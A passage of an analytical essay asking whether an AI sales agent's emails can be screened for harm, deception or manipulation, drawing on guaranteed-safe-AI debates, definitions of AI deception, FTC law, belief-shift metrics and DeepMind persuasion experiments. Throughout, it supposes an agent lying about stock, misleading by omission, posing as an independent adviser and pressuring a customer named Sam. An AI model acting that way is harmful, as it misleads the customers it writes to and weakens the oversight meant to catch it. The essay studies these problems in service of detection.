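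The rule would also apply to messages that seem harmless. "Your order has shipped" does harm if the order is still in the warehouse and the customer has returned his rented machine, as does "Your invoice is attached" if the invoice is for goods he never received.

Suppliers could instead send doubtful messages to a person. In the example with three texts, suppose the check refers every text with a risk of harm above 1 per cent. A person would then read the 1,000 emails about the last two units and the 500 requests for card numbers, or 60 per cent of everything the agent writes. To do better than the program, that person would also need the stock record and some knowledge of the customer. Referral can work well because the person looks at the context, so it is a case of giving the check access to *c*.

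### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Supporters and critics of guaranteed safe AI have argued about many of these limits, usually with systems more dangerous than a sales agent in mind. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, supports formal verification but thinks its advocates claim too much for it. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he objects that a world model and a safety specification only shift the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather put the effort into asking directly which harms are likely and why.

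His main example is Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal that machines that make DNA be required to verify that their products are safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied in a comment on Nora Ammann's post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that he and Tegmark had assumed something like a biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences. The gatekeeper would then only need to confirm that a sequence is on the list.

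This applies the first way out, with fewer messages, to DNA. It partly supports Hatfield-Dodds's complaint, since the board now has to make the hard judgement. But the board can take its time over each sequence, and the machine can then use the answer indefinitely. The method is less secure for sentences, because a board could approve "only two units are left" and it would be false on a day when there are forty.

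Andrew Dickson makes a more general criticism in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. In the passages that Ammann quotes, he argues that proofs about AI systems will apply only to simplified and uncertain representations of the world. He tells readers not to expect, for example, chatbots proven never to misinform anyone.

Ammann accepts that a model never matches the world perfectly, but she denies that it has to. She relies on sound over-approximation, which means using a model that leaves some things open but is never wrong about what it does specify. For example, a model might specify only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. That doesn't give the exact temperature, but it is enough to prove that a part which melts at 60 degrees won't melt. For viruses, she suggests checking whether any protein in the virus could help it enter a human cell. If none could, the virus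 cannot infect anyone, and no one needs to simulate a whole body. She acknowledges that this test would also rule out some helpful gene therapies, so, as with the 950 harmless emails, the guarantee requires stopping some things that would have been fine.

Ammann also expects AI to make models and proofs much easier to produce. The talk *Provably Safe AI* reports tests in which people wrote a specification and an AI system wrote a program that provably met it. The success rate was 82 per cent in the programming language Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. These rates are likely to rise, but the tests started from a specification that people had already written, and nobody knows how to write one for the email to Sam.

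On messages to individual people, Ammann largely agrees with the critics. She considers the approach less suitable when the result depends on particular individuals whose differences don't average out. An electricity company can predict the demand of a million households quite well without knowing when any one of them will boil a kettle, but a supplier who writes to Sam needs to know about Sam. She also calls the approach unpromising for safe chatbots, because natural language is so open-ended that a formal specification of safety seems out of reach.

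One commenter, who had attended the workshop where "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" was drafted, complained that advocates exclude natural language when they discuss feasibility, but appeal to the need for guarantees about current AI when they argue that their work is important. The complaint is partly justified. Ammann does not present the approach as a complete solution, and she recommends it for power grids, supply chains and secure software, but the systems she wants to contain include ones that may be unsafe to talk to because they could model and exploit human psychology.

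On this point, another commenter asked "how one produces a sound overapproximation of human psychology". It is clear what a cautious bound on a temperature looks like, but the obvious candidate for a reader, the set of possible behaviours that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, would probably block many ordinary messages.

A reply in the same thread proposes a bound that doesn't require a detailed model of the mind. It assumes that a person is safe from any hostile message shorter than some number of bits, *N*. Ammann had described a way to limit an AI system to conveying one bit per use. If a proof shows that the system's solution is correct and that no other solution is, the system can only choose whether to give the answer or withhold it. People could then use the system up to *N* times. The commenter admits that nobody knows a good value for *N*, and that a thousand hostile bits in a minute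 are probably more dangerous than a thousand over a year. Information could also leak through side channels, such as how long the system takes to answer.

This has the form of a sound over-approximation, but it helps little with ordinary correspondence. Hundreds of wordings would correctly give Sam the stock level, and the agent can add pressure through its choice among them. Even a one-bit message can be harmful, such as a wrong "yes" when Sam asks whether a unit is safe to run on his power supply.

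## Deception and the reader's beliefs

A supplier who cannot check an email for harm in general might check it for deception instead, since few people will defend a lie in a sales email. That check also requires more than the text, because definitions of deception refer to somebody's beliefs as well as to words. Researchers disagree about whose beliefs count.

### Two definitions

Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) report in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* that 39 per cent of the 18 papers in their earlier review of deceptive game-playing programs gave no formal definition of deception.

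An old definition of "deceive" is "to cause to believe what is false". Philosophers object that it covers someone who gives a stranger wrong directions by mistake. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* that some philosophers therefore define deceiving as intentionally creating a false belief, while knowing or believing that it is false. Under this intentional definition, the email deceives Sam only if it leads him to a false belief that the sender does not share and intended him to form.

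It is unclear whether a language model intends anything, so Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, chose a functional definition, which describes only what a signal does. They adapted it from biologists who study animal signals. A hoverfly with a wasp's stripes deceives a bird in this sense, although the fly has no plan. The definition has three conditions:

1. A receiver registers something, *Y*, from a signaller. *Y* can be a silence.
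2. The receiver responds in a way that (a) benefits the signaller and (b) would be appropriate if *Y* meant *X*.
3. *X* is not the case.

The biologists' definition did not count silence as deception. Kenton and colleagues added it because people expect an AI system to cooperate with them, whereas animals in a fight don't expect cooperation from each other. The condition that the deceiver benefits separates deception from error. Developers can't remove every error, but they can change what the system benefits from. Kenton and colleagues suggest measuring this benefit by the system's training objective, such as a higher reward. White lies count as deception because it doesn't matter whether the receiver also benefits.

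The survey *AI Deception* (2025) builds on this definition but changes the last condition. The receiver's belief must differ from what the signaller believes, but it need not be false. Suppose two units are in stock, but the agent misreads the record as forty and writes "only two units are left" to get a quick sale. Sam now believes something true, so this is deception under the survey's definition but not under the one from Kenton and colleagues.

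The verdicts are reversed when the agent makes the opposite mistake. It misreads forty as two, reports two in good faith, and Sam orders. If the order raises the agent's reward, the case meets every condition that Kenton and colleagues list, so their benefit condition does not exclude an error that happens to benefit the agent. *AI Deception* treats such cases as incidentally beneficial errors. It counts a false statement as strategic only if the statement becomes more likely as the reward for it rises, recurs in similar situations, and measurably changes what receivers believe and do. A supplier could look for this pattern by comparing a few thousand sent emails with the stock records from the days they were sent, but no one could find it in a single email.

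The survey's definition also depends on the signaller's psychology. It does not require intention, but anyone who applies it has to establish what the signaller believes, and for a language model that is hardly easier than establishing what it intends. Some researchers use a model's written reasoning as a stand-in for its beliefs and intentions, but according to the survey, it is uncertain whether such reasoning amounts to genuine intention.

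Here is how much of each condition the text of an email can show:

| Condition | Who requires it | What the text shows | What else a check needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reader takes the message to mean something | All three definitions | The literal claim | What this reader infers |
| That something is false | The intentional definition; Kenton and colleagues | Almost nothing, unless the text contradicts itself | The facts, such as stock and delivery records |
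| The sender does not believe it | The intentional definition; *AI Deception* | Nothing reliable | What the agent had read and how it understood it |
| The sender meant the reader to believe it | The intentional definition | Hints in the wording | The sender's purpose |
| The reader acts on it | Both functional definitions | The action the email requests | What the reader does |
| The action benefits the sender | Both functional definitions | Hints, such as an offer for sale | The agent's objective |

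The text alone is not enough to establish any of the six conditions. It helps most with the first, because it gives the literal meaning, but readers usually infer more than the literal meaning.

### What Sam infers from "only two units are left"

Suppose there really are two units in the warehouse, but a lorry will bring 500 more tomorrow at the same price. The email is accurate, but Sam wrongly concludes from it that he must order today or miss the offer.

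The philosopher Paul Grice called this kind of inference, which goes beyond what a statement literally says, an implicature. He explained that people draw such inferences because they expect others in a conversation to cooperate, which includes giving the information that matters. A helpful seller who knew about the lorry would mention it. Sam assumes the seller is being helpful, so he takes the silence to mean that there is no lorry.

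One can usually recognise an implicature by trying to cancel it. "Only two units are left, but 500 more arrive tomorrow" is consistent and gives Sam no reason to hurry. "Only two units are left, and there are forty" contradicts itself, because the number is part of the literal meaning of the first half.

A speaker lies by saying something he believes to be false, but he can also mislead by saying only true things and letting the listener infer something false. He can then protest that he never claimed it. Language models can mislead in this way too. Starace and colleagues cite an experiment in which models phrased legislative text to shift how people would interpret it, while keeping it literally accurate.

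An implicature depends on the reader as well as the words. If Sam saw the delivery date on the supplier's website this morning, he will not infer that stock is running out. Nearly every customer who doesn't know about the lorry will infer it, and a good language model can predict this from the sentence. To find out that the inference is false, the model needs the delivery schedule and a reason to look there, since the email does not mention deliveries. A program that only compares each claim in the email with a record would confirm the claim about stock and pass the email.

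### Five cases

The cases below differ in what is true, what the sender believes and what Sam believes. In each case, the sender is the agent, and Sam could use a P40 but is in no hurry.

| Case | Facts and message | Are the words true? | Sender's belief | Sam's belief before | Sam's belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | Forty in stock; "only two units are left" | No | There are forty | No view on stock | Two are left, so he must hurry |
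| True but misleading statement | Two in stock, 500 arrive tomorrow; "only two units are left" | Yes | There are two, and 500 are coming | No view on stock | Two are left, so he must hurry |
| Honest error | Forty in stock, but the agent misread the record; "only two units are left" | No | There are two | No view on stock | Two are left, so he must hurry |
| Omission | Two in stock, 500 arrive tomorrow; "your quote is attached" | Yes | Sam wrongly thinks the maker has stopped producing the P40 | No more will ever arrive | No more will ever arrive |
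| False statement to a reader who distrusts the sender | Forty in stock; "only two units are left" | No | There are forty | There are plenty | There are plenty |

The lie counts as deception under every definition if Sam acts on it. The misleading statement does too, if the agent meant him to hurry and gains from his order. The definitions differ on the honest error in the way described above.

The omission is harder to classify. Sam's belief doesn't change, so nobody has caused it in the ordinary sense. Kenton and colleagues would still count the silence as deception if Sam responds to it in a way that benefits the agent. Abdulhai and colleagues note that some philosophers also count letting a person continue in a false belief. But if every such silence were deception, a seller would have to correct any mistaken belief a customer might have, which is more than most people expect.

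In the last case, the agent has lied, and Sam has learned only that the supplier still uses this trick. This is a failed attempt if deception is defined as requiring a false belief. *AI Deception* describes the intentional view as concerned with the deliberate attempt, and on that reading the lie counts as deception even though it failed. A true statement can also deceive a reader who distrusts the agent. If two units are left and the agent knows that Sam disbelieves everything it writes, it can deceive him about the stock by writing that two units are left.

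Four of the five cases contain the same sentence, so a text-only check treats them alike. If the check can also use the stock record, it can block the lie, the honest error and the lie that Sam ignores, but it still passes the misleading statement and the omission. A supplier would probably want this check, because false stock figures are bad for business whether or not anyone believes them. But it tests for falsehood, not deception. Under the intentional definition, two of the three emails it blocks deceive nobody, and one of the two it passes does deceive someone.

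### How the law judges an overall impression

Regulators and courts have long had to decide, without access to anyone's mind, whether an advertisement deceives. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US federal agency that polices deceptive selling, described its test in a letter to Congress (FTC, 1983). A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they choose.

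None of these elements concerns the seller's beliefs, though the FTC will presume that a reading is reasonable if the seller intended it. The elements also don't require that anyone has already been deceived, so they suit a gatekeeper who checks messages before readers see them.

The test uses a reasonable reader in place of the actual one. A baker who sells Danish pastry in America does not deceive the few people who might believe it all comes from Denmark. But a claim can be deceptive even if most reasonable consumers read it correctly, as long as it misleads a significant minority of them. If a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one.

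Whether an advertisement is deceptive depends on the net impression it gives as a whole. Accurate text may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. So a supplier who advertised "only two units are left" and mentioned tomorrow's delivery in small print could not rely on the small print to correct the impression. If the first contact with a buyer was deceptive, telling him the truth later may not undo the deception either.

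When a seller aims an advertisement at a particular group, the FTC judges it by its effect on a reasonable member of that group. For example, the FTC would judge an advertisement for a cure by its effect on terminally ill people if the seller is targeting them, and an advertisement to doctors in light of what doctors know. The same words can therefore be acceptable in a medical journal and deceptive in a leaflet for patients, which illustrates the second premise of the argument about harm.

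The letter also gives some support to text-only checks. The FTC treats the wording of an express claim as establishing its meaning, and it can often identify an implied claim by examining the advertisement, without asking consumers what they understood. But even then it considers the overall context, including the nature of the transaction, and someone still has to find out whether the implied claim is true.

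A reader's impression of a message depends partly on who appears to be speaking and why. The FTC has found deception where a sales representative misrepresented the purpose of the first contact with customers. Its later policy, in the Federal Register (2016), also applies the net-impression test to an advertisement's format, for example when an advertisement looks like a news article. An agent could write to Sam posing as an independent adviser who has heard that two units are left, and Sam would probably trust that more than the same sentence from the supplier. No one could tell from the body of the email alone that the adviser doesn't exist.

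A second American law relies more on evidence from readers. The Lanham Act is mainly a trademark statute, but the provision quoted in the *BeebeTMLaw 5.0 False Advertising Chapter* (2019) also lets people, typically competitors, sue over commercial advertising that misrepresents goods or services through a false or misleading description of fact. Courts presume that a literally false statement deceived consumers, but the competitor has to prove that a merely misleading one did.

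A recent appeal involved two companies that each claimed to be the first African American-owned company to distil bourbon in Kentucky (State Bar of Michigan, *e-Journal Summary*, 2026). Brough Brothers had opened its own distillery in 2020. The owners of Fresh Bourbon had made theirs two years earlier, at another company's distillery. Brough Brothers sued and lost because it had no evidence that customers had been misled. It needed that evidence because the court considered a statement literally false only if no possible framing made it true, and "first" was true on at least one framing.

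The usual evidence of what readers believed is a survey. One home pregnancy test estimated how many weeks the user had been pregnant, counting from ovulation, while doctors count from about two weeks earlier. The revised package mentioned ovulation, but the TMCA's *In What Way is False Advertising False* reports that 16.0 to 17.3 per cent of people surveyed still thought the estimate was the same as a doctor's. In an opinion published by FindLaw, the appeal court upheld the finding that the revised package was misleading, although roughly five in six respondents had not made the mistake.

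The boundary between the two categories is not sharp. An advertisement can be literally false "by necessary implication" when the implied claim is so plain that a court treats it as part of what the words state. The TMCA warns that it is hard to predict when a court will do this. In an example from *Implied Claims and Communication Surveys*, "Try Painkiller X before bed" does not state or necessarily imply that the maker designed the drug for nighttime use, but many viewers may think so.

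Under this scheme, "only two units are left" is literally false when there are forty. If there are two but 500 more are due tomorrow, the statement is at most misleading, and a competitor would have to show what customers concluded from it, unless a court found the implication unavoidable. This works for a slogan that a million people read, but it fits an agent's correspondence poorly. If the agent writes each customer a different email, only Sam has read the one to Sam, so the targeted group has one member. A supplier could survey customers about phrases the agent often uses, but the results would describe customers in general, and the agent may have chosen the phrase because of information it had about Sam.

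### Measuring the shift in a listener's beliefs

Abdulhai and colleagues tried to measure the effect on the listener directly. They describe the world as a list of facts, φ, each of them 1 if true and 0 if false. The listener's beliefs, *b*, give each fact a number between 0 and 1. The distance between φ and *b* is the sum of the gaps, fact by fact. Their measure, belief misalignment, is the increase in this distance over a conversation, divided by the number *n* of messages the speaker sent:

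belief misalignment = (1/*n*) × (‖φ − *b*<sub>after</sub>‖ − ‖φ − *b*<sub>before</sub>‖)

In Sam's case, it is true that stock is low today and that more units arrive this week. Before the email he gives each a probability of 0.5, so his distance from the truth is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Afterwards he gives the first 0.95 and the second 0.1, so the distance is 0.05 + 0.9 = 0.95. The score is the change in distance, −0.05, which means the email has left Sam slightly better informed, because what he learned about today's stock outweighs his mistake about the delivery. If only the delivery counts, the score is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and the email is clearly misleading. The measure is meant to cover the facts the listener cares about, so whoever applies it has to know what those are. The omission in the table scores zero either way, because Sam was already wrong.

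In the experiments, one language model played a speaker with something to gain, and another played a listener with no reason to be suspicious. A language model also estimated the listener's beliefs. The speaker's four tasks were persuading a buyer to view a house, giving nutrition advice, appealing for charity and negotiating over a set of items. Twenty people rated 60 of the conversations for deception on a scale of 1 to 5. Abdulhai and colleagues then computed the correlation between these ratings and each of five automatic measures, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

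| Measure | What it records | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | How much further from the truth the listener ends up | 0.788 |
| Deceptive regret | How far the listener's beliefs move, in any direction | 0.738 |
| Deception count | Share of the speaker's messages that a model judges deceptive | 0.672 |
| Falsehood count | Share of the speaker's messages that a model judges false | 0.609 |
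| Deception rating | How deceptive a model judges each message to be, from 1 to 5 | 0.584 |

The two measures based on the listener's beliefs did best. Belief misalignment may have beaten deceptive regret by chance. If each conversation is one data point, the 95 per cent interval around belief misalignment's 0.788 runs from about 0.67 to 0.87, which includes deceptive regret's 0.738. Belief misalignment's lead over the falsehood count is more convincing.

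The averages for the four tasks show the same pattern. The charity conversations had the lowest falsehood count (0.167) and the highest belief misalignment (0.512), while the negotiations had the highest falsehood count (0.398) and the lowest misalignment (0.362). Speakers in the charity task apparently misled listeners with few false statements. The scores vary a lot within each task, so this evidence is only suggestive.

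None of the five measures is text-only, because the judging models also received the true facts. The experiment therefore compares two ways to use context, and finds that people's idea of deception is closer to the effect on the listener's beliefs than to the number of false statements. It is weaker evidence that a program can infer a real customer's beliefs, because the listener was a trusting language model. Sam may be more suspicious, and he knows things about his machine and his supplier that such a listener would not.

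A supplier could still use the method as a check. Before sending an email, the supplier gives a language model the draft and what it knows about Sam. The model reads the draft in his place and outputs what he would then believe about stock and deliveries. Code or another model compares these beliefs with the records. This would have a good chance of catching the 500 units, which a claim-by-claim comparison misses.

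Abdulhai and colleagues also used the measure to train a speaker in the house-viewing task. Belief misalignment was 0.49 for a standard version of a small Llama model and 0.11 for the version they trained. They report no significant loss of performance, but the trained version's average task score was 0.40, against 0.53 for the standard one, so honesty may have led to fewer viewings. Telling a model to be truthful was unreliable. With that instruction, belief misalignment was 0.33 for one larger model and 0.75 for another, the worst result in the comparison. All of these models are much weaker than current ones, so the scores are poor evidence of how often an agent would mislead people today. Training on the measure teaches a model to leave a simulated listener with true beliefs, but real readers may infer something else from the same words.

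### Policing falsehood instead

*Truthful AI* (2021) proposes a standard that leaves out the sender's intention and, as far as possible, the reader's beliefs. It starts from the norms and laws that govern human honesty, such as those against fraud, perjury and defamation, and suggests that the differences between people and AI systems allow more precise standards for AI. Its basic offence is the negligent falsehood, a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false, where the system could feasibly have recognised this.

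An agent that has access to the stock record and writes "two" when the record gives forty has written a negligent falsehood, whether it lied or misread. If the agent repeated a wrong number from the record, its statement is false but probably not negligent. An assessor needs the record and some idea of what the agent could have known. The assessor does not need to know whether the agent meant to deceive, whether Sam believed the statement or whether he lost money.

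This definition is easier to apply because it leaves out the parts of context that are hardest to access. What remains is mostly a comparison between a claim and the world, which a program can attempt with some error. The verdict also depends less on the recipient, so an outside body could apply one standard to every customer's email. And the definition covers honest errors, which the intentional definition excuses even though they mislead Sam just as badly.

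A standard that rules out only negligent falsehoods still allows true statements that mislead, such as "Only two units are left" when 500 more arrive tomorrow, or "your quote is attached". *Truthful AI* distinguishes this narrow truthfulness from a broader kind that also rules out misleading people, but applying the broader kind requires answering the questions about readers that the narrow standard avoids. Like other proxies for harm, narrow truthfulness would probably track harm less well once an agent learned to sell with true sentences that mislead. The agent could also pressure Sam without giving him any false belief.

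Even the narrow standard depends partly on readers. "Left" might mean left in this warehouse, while a branch in the next town has thirty. Anyone judging whether the sentence is false must first choose an interpretation, and *Truthful AI* gives weight to how listeners would understand it. This is still far easier than finding out what Sam believes, because it only requires considering a typical customer, much as the FTC considers a reasonable consumer.

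The proposal has a partial answer to misleading truths, called truthfulness amplification. If a system reliably avoids false statements, people can question it about its other statements. Sam could reply, "Do you know anything about deliveries that would make me wait?" The agent would break the standard if it answered "no". But it could avoid the question, and Sam has to suspect something before he asks.

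Before each email goes out, a gatekeeper could send the agent a fixed question on Sam's behalf: would the customer feel misled if he saw everything you have read? This takes one extra call to the model and needs no survey of customers. But it works only if the agent's answer is truthful and the agent can judge what Sam would infer, and the gatekeeper cannot confirm either from the answer alone.

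## Persuasion, manipulation and the reader's response

An email that states only facts and creates no false beliefs can still push someone into a bad decision. Suppose the agent emails Sam at 4:50 on a Friday afternoon to say that two units are left and the discount ends at five. If both statements are true and Sam draws no wrong conclusion from them, the agent has not deceived him. It may still have manipulated him, but the text gives a checker little help in deciding whether it did.

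### Four kinds of influence

Akbulut and colleagues use "persuasion" for any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion does this with relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. The persuader is open about the goal, and the person has a chance to consider the evidence and reject it. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias. Akbulut and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation. Coercion forcibly removes options. Kamenica (2019) makes a similar distinction in economics, defining persuasion as influence through information and classing payments and threats as incentives.

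To persuade Sam rationally, the agent might send him a test report on the P40's power consumption and hold the price for a month while he reads it. To coerce him, it might write that the supplier will stop servicing his old machine unless he orders today. To deceive him, it might claim that two units are left when there are forty.

A threat is usually easy to recognise in a text, but this one coerces Sam only if nobody else can service the machine. If three other firms in town would do it, the email is merely rude. Manipulation has no typical wording. "Only two units are left" is a plain answer if Sam has asked about the stock. The same sentence is manipulative if the agent has learned from his old emails that he panics about shortages and mentions the stock to stop him comparing prices, because manipulation is defined by what the sender is trying to do to Sam's reasoning.

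### What manipulative cues leave open

Nobody can read the sender's aim or the reader's reasoning from a message, so researchers look for manipulative cues, which are features of wording that they count as signs of manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues consulted outside experts and chose eight cues from earlier work by El-Sayed and colleagues. Most of these cues depend on facts that the message does not contain.

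| Cue | What it covers | What a check needs besides the words |
|---|---|---|
| False urgency or scarcity | Pressing someone to act by stressing a deadline or a shortage | How much time or stock there is |
| False promises | Tempting someone with a reward that is very unlikely to arrive | Whether the sender can and will deliver |
| Appeal to fear | Exaggerating a danger or inventing one | How serious the danger is |
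| Othering and maligning | Giving an out-group bad traits, or blaming someone unfairly | Whether the blame is justified |
| Doubt in the environment | Making someone distrust the people, institutions or media around them | Whether those sources are reliable |
| Doubt in perception | Questioning someone's abilities, judgement or memory | What happened, and what the person can do |
| Appeal to guilt | Making someone feel that he has acted badly | Little, unless deserved guilt is acceptable |
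| Social conformity pressure | Pressing someone to follow a group's norms | Little |

"Order by five o'clock" creates false urgency if the discount will still be available on Monday, but it helps the reader if the discount really ends at five. Similarly, "we will ship by Friday" is a false promise only if the unit will not leave by Friday.

The written definition of false urgency covers pressure that stresses limited time or creates a sense of scarcity, and it doesn't require either to be untrue. A judge who follows this definition would flag the honest email to Sam, but one who takes the word "false" in the cue's name literally would need the stock record to decide.

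Akbulut and colleagues used a language model as a judge to detect the cues. On clear examples that experts had labelled, the judge was 94.8 per cent accurate. On a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it matched human labels only 57.3 per cent of the time. The human labels were not very reliable either. In a small comparison on the harder set, experts agreed slightly with the judge (0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and not at all with lay raters (−0.046). Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge has captured a more stable idea of the cues, but 0.15 is too close to chance to support much. They attribute the difficulty to the cues being open to interpretation and lacking precise linguistic markers. Missing facts probably contribute too, since nobody can tell whether a warning exaggerates a danger without knowing how large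 the danger is.

### The DeepMind experiments

Even a perfect count of cues would predict outcomes poorly if cues were only weakly related to whether people change their minds. Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, tested this relationship on 10,101 people. They ran nine studies, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the United Kingdom, the United States and India).

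Each participant first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, for example on whether the police should use live facial recognition. About a third then read cards with one-sided arguments. The others chatted for at least five exchanges with the language model Gemini 3 Pro, which had hidden instructions to shift their opinions in a set direction. For half of these participants, the model was also told to use manipulative cues, while for the rest it was given only that goal and told not to invent facts or deceive anyone.

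Participants then gave their opinion again and had the chance to act on it. In the policy studies they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign. In finance they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and could stake a bonus on their choice. In health they chose between two food supplements and could trade some of their bonus for a trial. The campaigns, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants learned this only at the end.

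Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only in the policy studies. There, 30.3 per cent of the model's replies contained at least one cue when it had been told to use them, and 8.8 per cent did when it had been given only the goal. Fear, maligning and guilt were the most common. The outcomes differed much less between the two conditions. The percentages below come from the participant counts Akbulut and colleagues published. "Strengthened" covers people who did not start opposed to the model's side and moved at least halfway to the end of the scale. "Switched" covers people who started on the other side and crossed over.

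| Subject and outcome | Told to use cues | Given only the goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: switched | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: switched | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: switched | 55% | 41% | 46% |
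| Health: paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

On policy questions, the model changed more minds than the cards did, but the instruction to manipulate made no significant difference to any of the four outcomes, including petition signatures. A filter that counted cues would have rated one version of the model more than three times as bad as the other, although the two changed opinions about equally often. The study was too small to rule out a difference, and the data are consistent with the instruction changing the share of people who switched sides by anything from a drop of about three percentage points to a rise of about ten.

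The finance and health studies complicate this result. In finance, significantly more people strengthened their view when the model was instructed to manipulate. In health, the instruction significantly raised the shares who strengthened their view and who switched. Without it, the model did worse than the cards at strengthening people's preferences. These differences may have little to do with cues. Participants found the health chatbot repetitive and not very knowledgeable, especially when it had only the goal, and the health cards looked like reviews from other users, which may have made them unusually convincing. The study cannot show whether cues explain the differences, because nobody counted them in these two subjects.

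Akbulut and colleagues also compared individual policy conversations and found that people changed their beliefs less often when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it maligned others or cast doubt on the person's environment. This does not show that appeals to fear are harmless, because the model may have used them when someone was already resisting, in which case the resistance explains both the appeal and its failure. The significance tests also lack a correction for the number of comparisons. Eight cues and four outcomes make 32 possible pairs, and one or two would look significant by chance alone.

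Results also differed between countries. Of the 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US, 22 were significant, compared with five of the 12 between the UK and the US. Indian participants were more willing to commit money or sign up for something in the policy and health studies, although fewer of them strengthened their views. These comparisons combine people who talked to the model with people who read cards, so they may partly reflect general habits, such as a greater readiness to donate, and are weak evidence that the model itself works differently in India.

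All of these results concern whole conversations, whereas Sam has received one email. They also measure changes of mind rather than harm, so a participant who was persuaded by a good argument counts the same as one who gave in to pressure.

Cue counts are still useful to someone who objects to the manipulative process itself, whatever its outcome. A supplier could also use them to notice that its agent has started to behave as if told to manipulate customers. But they are poor predictors of how a particular message will affect its reader.

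### One report, two readers

Part of a message's effect depends on what the reader believed beforehand. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives an example in which every reader is perfectly rational and nobody lies.

A prosecutor wants a judge to convict. The judge wants to be right, so she convicts only if the defendant is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. She knows that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, so without further evidence she would acquit them all. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for example which tests to order and which witnesses to call, but must report the result honestly.

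His best investigation always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so in 3/7 of the cases where the defendant is innocent. After such a report, Bayes's rule gives the judge's new probability of guilt:

(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

This is just enough for her to convict. The report points to guilt in 60 per cent of cases, so she convicts 60 per cent of defendants, although she knows that only 30 per cent are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. Out of 100 defendants, she rightly convicts 30, wrongly convicts 30 and rightly acquits 40. She is right 70 times, as often as if she had acquitted everyone without looking at the evidence.

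Now give the same report to a judge who thinks only 10 per cent of defendants are guilty:

(0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 3/7) ≈ 0.1 / 0.486 ≈ 0.21

She acquits. To convince her, the prosecutor would need a stricter investigation, one that wrongly points to guilt in at most 1/9 of innocent cases. His conviction rate would then be at most 20 per cent. A third judge who shared the first one's beliefs but convicted only when she was 90 per cent sure would also acquit after reading the original report.

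An equipment supplier could do something similar with a free online test that tells customers whether their machine needs replacing. Suppose the test flags every failing machine and also 3/7 of the sound ones. The agent then writes, truthfully, "The test recommends a replacement." A customer who already thought there was a 30 per cent chance that his machine was failing now thinks it is 50 per cent and may order. One who started at 10 per cent reaches about 21 per cent and probably waits. The sentence is the same in both emails, so a text-only check cannot distinguish its effects on the two customers. The check also leaves out the test's false-alarm rate, which determines how strong the sentence is as evidence.

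In this model the sender knows the reader's starting belief, because both begin with the same one. Alonso and Câmara, in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, study senders and receivers who start from different beliefs, which is closer to the position of an agent that writes to customers it hardly knows. Real customers also don't apply Bayes's rule exactly. The example proves that even ideal reasoners can respond differently to the same honest message, but experiments are needed to measure how much actual people differ.

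### Does tailoring a message help?

If readers responded very differently to the same words, a message written for a particular reader should work better than a general one. Advertisers call this kind of tailoring microtargeting. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* notes that microtargeting rests on the assumption that different groups respond differently to the same input, and that researchers dispute this assumption. Evidence against large gains from tailoring is therefore some evidence that a text's effect does not depend heavily on its reader.

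The largest study found that personalisation made language models only slightly more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. Some models received personal information, such as the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it. Others had extra training on conversations that included such information and details such as age and party. Across all methods, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points to the average change in opinion (95 per cent interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no single method added more than one point. A model told simply to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinion by 8.34 points, and an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.60.

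Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, reached a more favourable conclusion from seven smaller studies with 1,788 people in total. In one, a language model wrote pairs of iPhone advertisements, such as one for an outgoing person and one for a reserved person. Participants said which they found more effective and then took a personality test. The more extraverted they were, the more they preferred the advertisement for extraverts. Results were similar for openness and conscientiousness, but not for agreeableness. In a follow-up with 471 people, the pattern largely persisted even when participants knew that an AI system had written the advertisements to suit different personalities.

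The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. In these advertisement studies, people compared two texts and said which worked better on them, while Hackenburg and colleagues measured how far opinions moved. Someone can prefer one advertisement to another without being persuaded to buy anything. In an earlier experiment, Hackenburg's group had also found no benefit from tailoring political messages to people's demographic details. When critics warned against reading too much into that result, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, agreed that it did not show personalisation to be ineffective and said they expected other methods to find an advantage. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) still describes the evidence as mixed.

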